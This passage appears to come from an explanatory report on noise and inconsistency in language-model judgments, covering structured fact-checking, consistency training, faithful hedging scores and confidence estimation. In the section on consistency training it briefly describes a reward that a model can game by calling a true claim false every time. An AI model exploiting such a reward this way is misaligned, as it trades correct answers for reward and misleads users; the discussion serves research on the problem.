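*Noise* recommends a set of habits called decision hygiene. Like handwashing, these habits prevent errors without anyone knowing which ones. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), Kahneman calls structuring the judgment the most important of them. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the book, describes a procedure that combines most of the habits.

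MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* sets out that procedure in three rules. The assessor decides in advance which aspects to assess, assesses each one separately from facts and on a predefined scale, and leaves the overall judgment until all the assessments are complete. The approach goes back to 1956, when Kahneman replaced the Israeli Army's general impressions of recruits with separate scores on six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the general impressions had. An intuitive judgment made after the scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

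Suppose the procedure is used to check the claim that a city doubled its bus fares in 2025 and now charges more than any other city in the country. The model might establish the fares before and after the change in one run, check whether the increase happened in 2025 in another, and compare the new fare with other cities' fares in a third. In each run, it has no access to the answers from the others. It answers "supported", "contradicted" or "not settled", using written definitions. For example, "supported" might require a source that gives the figure for the right city and year. A fixed rule then combines the answers, and the claim is judged true only if all three parts are supported.

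Splitting a claim can also make the verdict worse. If the model is right about each part 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three parts of a true claim right 86 percent of the time. At 85 percent per part, this falls to 61 percent. If a single question about the whole claim is right 70 percent of the time, splitting it in three helps only when each part is right more than 89 percent of the time. Splitting also biases the verdict towards "false". With 95 percent accuracy per part, a claim with one false part wrongly passes as true less than 5 percent of the time, while a true claim fails 14 percent of the time.

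Most evidence for structured judgments by models comes from grading, not fact-checking. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes work by Hashemi and colleagues in which scoring several defined qualities and calibrating the scores against human ratings halved the error in predicting those ratings. Some noise remains even with a defined scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models grading against a fixed list of criteria reproduced between 86 and 93 percent of their verdicts when the grading was repeated.

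Rules about how to decide can also replace noise with bias. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The case reports stayed the same in every run, and only the instructions to the chair and deputy changed. A chair with no particular style chose to operate immediately in 57 percent of runs, an autocratic chair in 93 percent and an avoidant chair in 2 percent.

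An autocratic or avoidant chair made the department look more reliable. All three runs agreed on 85 to 90 percent of cases with one of these styles, compared with 50 percent without a style. But under each style nearly every decision was the same, so chance alone would have produced agreement on 81 to 86 percent of cases. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31 without a style, and 0.20 and 0.31 with the two styles. Bai and colleagues had no agreed right answer for each patient, so they could not measure accuracy. Still, one chair chose immediate surgery in 93 percent of runs and the other in 2 percent, so they can't both have been close to the right answers.

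### Averaging estimates from one judge

People can improve a guess by averaging it with a second one. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess to each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than one guess. The benefit was larger for people who gave the second guess three weeks later, presumably because the delay made it more independent of the first. But the benefit is limited. In three real guessing contests, averaging a large number of guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people.

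Asking a model for five estimates in one reply may not give the same benefit. Jhang (2026) tested this on six models and settings, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. One question was how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 percent when asked for one number. When asked for five numbers with weights, it gave estimates from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.9 percent.

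The effect on accuracy varied by model. In one test, the model was told what had happened and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the ideal answer was close to 100 percent. Asking for five estimates increased the error of the open model gpt-oss-120b by about 10 percentage points and reduced Sonnet 5.5's by about 4. In a later experiment, asking for a weight with each estimate raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Averaging the estimates with those weights instead of taking a plain mean changed the errors by less than 0.1 point, so the increase came from asking for the weights rather than using them.

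Unlike the participants in the human studies, a model writes all five numbers in one text, which already contains the earlier numbers when it writes each new one. Separate runs are closer to the three-week delay. Averaging k separate estimates divides the variance of the noise by k but does not change the bias. If stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points and a bias of 10, the typical error of one estimate is √(10² + 14²) = 17 points. For an average of five, it is √(10² + 14²/5) = 12 points, and more runs cannot bring it below 10.

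### Fixing the evidence

Much of the variation in the answers of a chatbot that searches the web may come from the search. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that rewordings of one question often retrieved entirely different documents. Average accuracy hardly changed when the researchers gave every wording the same documents, so using the same documents removes a source of conflict but does not by itself make the answers more correct.

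A system can keep the evidence constant by searching once for each claim, saving the pages, and using them for every later question about it. A mistaken page would then mislead everyone who asks about that claim, so the saved pages should come from good sources, and the system should search again after a set time, which might be an hour for breaking news.

The order of the passages also matters, as the votes in the fact-checking study showed. Always using one order would hide this variation without resolving it, just as a stored answer would. Shuffling the passages and taking a vote takes more computation, but it prevents one arbitrary order from determining the verdict.

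Saved evidence also has to be about the claim. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the relevant passages and left only those written for other claims, the smaller model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and the Tribunal did so on 38. For example, the Tribunal called the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals refuted because of a passage about a prank website named React 365.

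### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also train a model to give the same verdict in every run and for every wording of a question. This takes extra compute during training but none when the model answers. *Position* (2026) argues that outputs are judged one at a time in most training, although consistency is a relation between several outputs, and proposes adding a consistency term to the usual training objective.

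The simplest version needs no correct answers to train on. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) put each question to a small model in 4 to 15 wordings, then trained the model to give the majority answer to all of them. They skipped questions without a majority. Across eleven datasets, agreement between answers to different wordings of a question rose by 11.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B. Its average F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 8.9 points, probably because the majority answer was right more often than the answer to a single wording.

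The method did less well where the majority was unreliable. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After training, Llama 3.2 3B's agreement on this dataset rose from 59 to 65 percent, but its F1 score fell from 35 to 30.

A reward formula in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) shows how this can happen. Existing methods reward a model for concentrating its answers, whatever they are. With two possible verdicts, the reward is

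reward = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is −0.61 when p is 0.7 and also when p is 0.3, and it reaches its maximum of 0 when p is 1 or 0. Because the formula doesn't take into account whether the claim is true, a model that starts with p = 0.3 on a true claim can earn the full reward by calling the claim false every time.

Developers can avoid this by rewarding agreement only when the answer is correct, which requires questions with known answers. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) did so for multiple-choice questions about videos and mathematics. Training on correctness alone had improved accuracy but made the models' final answers less consistent with their reasoning. Adding a reward for giving the same correct answer when the options were reordered fixed this and raised average accuracy by a further 2.2 points on the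 video questions and 1.5 on the mathematics questions. A model could still become consistently wrong on topics the training questions did not cover.

### Repeating the audit

After any of these changes, the auditor should repeat the audit and report accuracy and disagreement together. Suppose 200 claims have known answers. Before the change, the model is always right on 120 of them and always wrong on 20. It is right in 80 percent of runs on another 40, and in 30 percent of runs on the remaining 20. In the last row of the table, better evidence raises the 80 percent rate to 90 percent and the 30 percent rate to 80 percent. It also makes the model right in 90 percent of runs on 10 of the 20 claims it had always got wrong.

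| System | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Error from bias | Error from noise | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 21.0% | 10.6% | 15.7% | 5.3% | 1 |
| Stored first answer | 21.0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% | close to 0 |
| Vote of five | 19.5% | 4.9% | 17.1% | 2.5% | 5 |
| Single run with better evidence | 9.5% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 1 |

The stored answer produces the least disagreement of the four options. Better evidence leaves more disagreement than the other two remedies, but it is the only change that removes more than a small part of the errors. The company could then add a vote of five, which would remove most of the remaining noise.

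The auditor should run the old and new systems on the same claims and count the verdicts that only the old system got right and those that only the new one got right, because a small net gain can hide many new errors. These counts also help show how small a difference the audit can detect. Pavlíček and colleagues estimate that when 8 percent of verdicts change between right and wrong, an audit of 300 claims can reliably detect a difference of 4.6 percentage points. With 200 claims, the smallest detectable difference is about 5.6 points, so an audit of 200 claims could not confirm the 1.5-point gain from voting in the table.

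Some of the claims should be new, in case the developers adjusted the system to suit the old ones. The report should also give the number of claims on which the model is wrong in every run, before and after the change. If that number has risen while disagreement has fallen, the change has made some errors permanent. Those claims need better evidence or a human check, because asking the model again will no longer reveal the errors.

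## Telling the user how stable the verdict is

Suppose a company has given its chatbot better evidence and repeated the audit, and the model still calls some claims true in only 70 percent of runs. The company can still have the chatbot say "This is probably true" for those claims, which gives the user a reason to check, instead of "This is true", which hides the instability. This follows the goal of faithful uncertainty proposed by Yona and colleagues, in which the wording matches how consistently the model gives the same verdict.

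### Scoring a single answer

The score compares two numbers between 0 and 1. Intrinsic confidence is 1 minus the share of fresh answers that contradict an assertion. If a model answers "true" and 3 of 10 further answers are "false", its intrinsic confidence in "true" is 0.70. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only by the wording. Then

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence

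where the average covers every assertion in the answer. A flat answer with a decisiveness of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.70 scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. "Probably true" scores 1.0 if readers take it to mean 0.70. Too much hedging costs as much as too little: "possibly true", read as 0.50, would score 0.80.

Answers of "uncertain" need their own rule. Suppose a model answers "true" in 50 percent of runs, "false" in 20 percent and "uncertain" in 30 percent. If "uncertain" doesn't count as a contradiction, the intrinsic confidence in "true" is 0.80. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer that neither supports nor contradicts the assertion as half a contradiction, which would give 0.65.

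Faithful wording can also keep two users from getting conflicting advice when their runs return opposite verdicts. If a claim has p = 0.7 and a run returns "false", the intrinsic confidence in that verdict is 0.3. The faithful answer is "It is unlikely that this claim is false", which means much the same as "This is likely true".

The score depends on how the auditor samples. For a one-word answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises a confidence of 0.70 to 0.99. The flat answer's score then rises from 0.75 to 0.96, although its wording is the same. Returning a stored answer has a similar effect. The auditor should take samples at a stated temperature, preferably 1, with caching off and before any vote.

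### Averaging within bands of confidence

A plain average of these scores is misleadingly high for a model that always sounds certain. Suppose the model has a confidence of 1.0 on 900 answers and 0.3 on another 100, and states all of them without hedging, for a decisiveness of 1.0. Its average faithfulness is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, although it gives no warning about any of the unstable answers.

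The usual remedy is a measure called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The auditor sorts the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, averages the faithfulness within each band, and weights the bands equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, so its overall score is 0.5. According to Yona and colleagues, current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

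They describe 0.5 as the score of any strategy whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. By their formula, however, that is true only when the decisiveness is always at one extreme or the other. Other uninformative strategies do better:

| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Every answer sounds completely certain | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness varies at random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Every answer says "possibly", read as 0.50 | 0.75 |
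| Wording always matches the confidence | 1.00 |

A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 could therefore come from hedging every answer equally, which wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. An auditor can check for this by also reporting the average decisiveness in each band. If the average is 0.6 in both the lowest and highest bands, the hedges carry no information.

The baseline also changes when some bands are empty. If an auditor scores only majority verdicts on true-or-false claims, confidence is never below 0.5, so a model that always sounds certain will score about 0.75 over the remaining bands.

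### Estimating the confidence by sampling

The most direct way to estimate intrinsic confidence is to ask the model the same question again several times. Liu and colleagues use 20 further answers and note that 10 are generally enough. The auditor can count true-or-false verdicts directly, but for open questions must first group answers that mean the same thing, such as "1932" and "It opened in 1932".

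Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across such groups. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose that of ten answers about the year a bridge opened, seven mean 1932, two mean 1930 and one means 1923. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. If all ten had the same meaning, it would be 0. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers would give 2.30 even if they all named the same year.

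A common test of a confidence measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), cited by Yona and colleagues, found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task. The share of samples in an answer's group is easier to put into words. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* that the share in the largest group reflects variation about as well as semantic entropy and takes less computation. In the bridge example, that share is 0.7, which can be worded as "probably 1932". For a true-or-false claim, entropy adds no information beyond p.

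### Cheaper estimates

Running every question ten extra times may cost too much. Asking the model for a probability takes only one extra run, and with the strongest models the answer can be good evidence of belief. Relying on it is much riskier with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. In some tests in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence, but combining stated confidence with sampling can help.

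A developer can also read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which takes no extra runs. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that these probabilities depend strongly on the preceding text. Five open models answered questions from four datasets and stated a probability with each answer. Kim and Kang then kept the answers fixed and measured their token probabilities after different texts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. A product that withholds every answer below 0.5 would therefore withhold more of these answers if it measured them after the bare question.

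The prompt also changed which method looked better. The stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.702. The token probabilities did worse than that after the bare question (0.568) and better after the original prompt (0.757). Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. The main tests used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that answered without reasoning, but the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion. Kim and Kang recommend setting any threshold with the prompt that the product will use.

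Stated probabilities have a similar weakness. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one, and in 68 percent of pairs it received no more. Confidence also varied with how a correct answer was written. On one set of questions, the standard form got 0.114 more than an accepted alternative. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example with token probabilities. For a question about which lens is thicker at its edges, "Concave" got 0.82, while "Concave lens" got 0.59, the same as the wrong answer, "Convex".

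To avoid sampling many answers to each new question, Ni and colleagues trained an add-on to predict, from a model's internal state after it reads the question, how often the model's sampled answers would agree with its most likely one. The training data had more than 560,000 questions with 20 sampled answers each. Once trained, the add-on gives a confidence score in a single pass, before the model starts to answer. The researchers then adjusted the predictions using questions with known answers. With 1,000 of these, they reached about 98 percent of the performance they got by using known answers for all the training questions.

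After the first stage, the number estimates how steady the model is, and after the second, how likely the model is to be right. An auditor needs to find out which of these a product displays. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Ni and colleagues tested it only on three open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Different estimates of a model's confidence can disagree about the same text. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence at each step of models' reasoning traces. For QwQ-32B on a set of expert-level questions, average confidence was 0.82 from internal states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampling, while only 11 percent of the final answers were right. Part of the difference is scale, since the token-based method divides by an arbitrary constant. But across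 traces, the decisiveness of the wording also correlated at 0.63 with the token-based estimate and only 0.10 with resampling, so the choice of estimate can determine whether a model seems to express its confidence faithfully. In an audit of conflicting verdicts, resampling whole answers is the natural reference because it measures what the model would tell another user.

### Asking the model to hedge

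The easiest way to change the wording is to instruct the model. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG was between 0.36 and 0.54, and they stated most answers firmly, even when the answers were very unsteady. The best simple instruction for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. More elaborate prompts, such as those with worked examples or a promised reward, added at most about 0.08 more.

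The paper's method, MetaFaith, uses a second language model to write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The most effective version tells the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. Average cMFG rose by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the simple request, and human raters preferred the MetaFaith answers in 83 percent of comparisons.

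Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples of hedging. On PopQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, 0.68 to 0.69 with prompts containing only hedging language, and 0.75 with the full version. Saying "possibly" every time would also score 0.75. The human preference is some evidence that the hedges were more useful than a constant "possibly", but average decisiveness by band would be better evidence.

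Gani and colleagues found that prompts of this kind barely helped reasoning models. They also compared ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46 as the model picked up phrases of hesitation and self-correction, but its confidence, estimated from internal states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. These scores describe the wording of the traces, which many products hide, so they don't show how reasoning models word their final answers. Yona and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models did.

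### Training the model to hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained the model itself to hedge. For each of 5,654 questions, they drew ten answers from the model and measured how many of the others contradicted each one. They then added a matching hedge to each answer, using a table based on studies of how people interpret hedging phrases. For example, "possible" stands for a confidence of 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" for anything above 0.90. They then trained the model on these hedged answers. The method needs no answer key because the hedges reflect only how far the model agrees with itself.

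| Model | cMFG, usual prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

These results are for PopQA and for hedges within the sentence. Adding a separate sentence such as "It is likely" worked less well, with scores from 0.59 to 0.73. The larger OLMo model scored nearly as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three sets. Although the scores are close to 0.75, the published examples range from "unlikely" to "certain", so the models had learned to do more than hedge every answer equally.

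Once trained, such a model hedges in a single run. But the right hedge depends on the model's current knowledge, and the training examples don't change when that knowledge does. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. A developer who updates the model should therefore generate new examples and train it again.

The approach may also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried something similar with stated confidence on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Its preregistered test gave a negative result, and a positive one came only after a later change to the analysis or method.

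### Showing the count

A product can also show the user the results of repeated runs, such as "In ten runs, the model answered 'true' seven times and 'false' three times." This needs no special training, and the user doesn't have to guess what "probably" means. It takes ten runs, but a fact-checking service could do them once for each popular claim and store the count with the answer.

Ten runs are too few to support fine distinctions about how stable a verdict is. With seven "true" verdicts out of ten, the 95 percent interval for p, the probability that a run returns "true", is 0.40 to 0.89. In the table used by Eikema and colleagues, that range runs from "somewhat doubtful" to "very likely". The display should explain that the count measures how consistently the model gives the same verdict, since many readers will take seven out of ten as a 70 percent chance that the claim is true.

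The way a display shows uncertainty can affect how people use a model's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four display conditions in a user study. Participants' average confidence in the model's answers was about the same in all four, between 3.4 and 3.6 on a five-point scale. But people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens agreed with the model more often than people in some of the other conditions. A company should therefore test whether a count makes users check the unstable answers, as well as whether they like it.

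### The cost of declining to answer

Instead of hedging, a model can decline to answer whenever its confidence is low. Yona and colleagues simulated this with 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. The confidence scores closely matched the share of answers that were correct, but right and wrong answers often had similar scores (AUROC 0.71). Reducing the errors from 25 to 5 percent of all questions meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers.

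Out of 1,000 questions, the model initially answers 750 correctly and 250 incorrectly. After the change, it answers about 360 correctly and 50 incorrectly and declines the other 590, so about 12 percent of its answers are still wrong. Under the same simulated distributions, reducing that share to 5 percent would mean discarding about 97 percent of the correct answers, although that figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions near the top.

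A model with a better confidence measure discards fewer correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature for realistic factual questions, it would discard about 28 percent of its correct answers to reach the same target. That share falls below 5 percent only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Declining to answer still makes sense when a wrong answer could do serious harm, but as a general policy it withholds much correct information.

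A model that is unsure of an answer can give it with a suitable hedge instead of declining. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. Declining to give any of them loses the 60 right answers, while stating them all without a hedge misleads users about the other 40. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns users that any of the 100 could be wrong, though it doesn't show which ones are.

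Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging is attainable, while eliminating error is not. To avoid all errors without constantly declining to answer, a model would need an internal signal that separates true answers from false ones, and they suspect no such signal exists for many obscure facts. Faithful hedging only requires the model to detect its own confidence, which its weights determine, and choose words to match. They acknowledge the opposing view that models do represent the truth and researchers need better probes to find it, but doubt that such a representation covers all the rare facts people ask about.

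The argument shows that the target exists, but not that training will reach it. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without detecting anything about its own state. An auditor can check for this by comparing obscure claims that the model answers consistently with equally obscure claims on which its answers vary. If it hedges equally on both, it is responding to the topic. The argument also covers only half of the score, because decisiveness depends on readers as well as on the model.

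### How people and models use hedges

Readers disagree about what a hedge means. If half of them take "probably" to mean 0.60 and half 0.85, then for an answer with a confidence of 0.70 the word is too weak for the first group and too strong for the second. Averaging the two readings to 0.725 would give a faithfulness of 0.975 and hide both errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents each phrase by a distribution of probabilities. Its system estimates the confidence of a finished answer, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, finds phrases with a similar distribution and has a language model rewrite the answer. The system improved calibration by up to 58 percent and the paper's own measure of faithfulness by up to 66 percent. Unlike cMFG, that measure compares the wording with whether the answer is correct.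 Language models rated the phrases, and their disagreements may not resemble those of human readers.

A hedge could still be useful if a model always used it for the same level of confidence, even an unusual one, because users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence when it used that hedge on one set of questions, then checked how well the average predicted its confidence on other questions. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. A user who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it says "likely" on one subject could be badly misled on another.

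The models also used different hedges at similar levels of confidence. The ranking of their phrases by confidence was fairly consistent across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For now, it may be safer to tell users only whether an answer is steady or unsteady than to rely on the difference between "likely" and "very likely".

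### Steady errors

A model that gives the same false answer every time without hedging is perfectly faithful. Faithful hedging will flag fewer mistakes as models' answers become more consistent. It would have left nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in *Humanity's First Exam* unmarked, because most of them recurred in every run.

A model can therefore be faithful without being calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.70 in each of 100 answers and always says "probably", which is read as 0.70. Its faithfulness is 1.0 however many answers are right, but it is calibrated only if about 70 are. Methods that improve one can damage the other. When Liu and colleagues combined hedging instructions with Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method designed to match confidence to accuracy, cMFG fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

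Users mainly want to know whether the answer is right, so a publisher that has claims with known answers should use them to measure how often the verdict is right at each level of agreement between runs. Suppose all ten runs agreed on 120 such claims, and the verdict was right on 108 of them, or 90 percent. On another 30, seven of the ten runs agreed, and the majority verdict was right on 18, or 60 percent. The publisher could then write: "The model gave this answer in seven of ten runs. On similar claims, answers with this much agreement were right about 60 percent of the time." With only 30 claims, the 95 percent confidence interval for that figure is 42 to 75 percent, so "a little better than a guess" might be fairer. The unanimous verdicts also need a warning, because one in ten was wrong.
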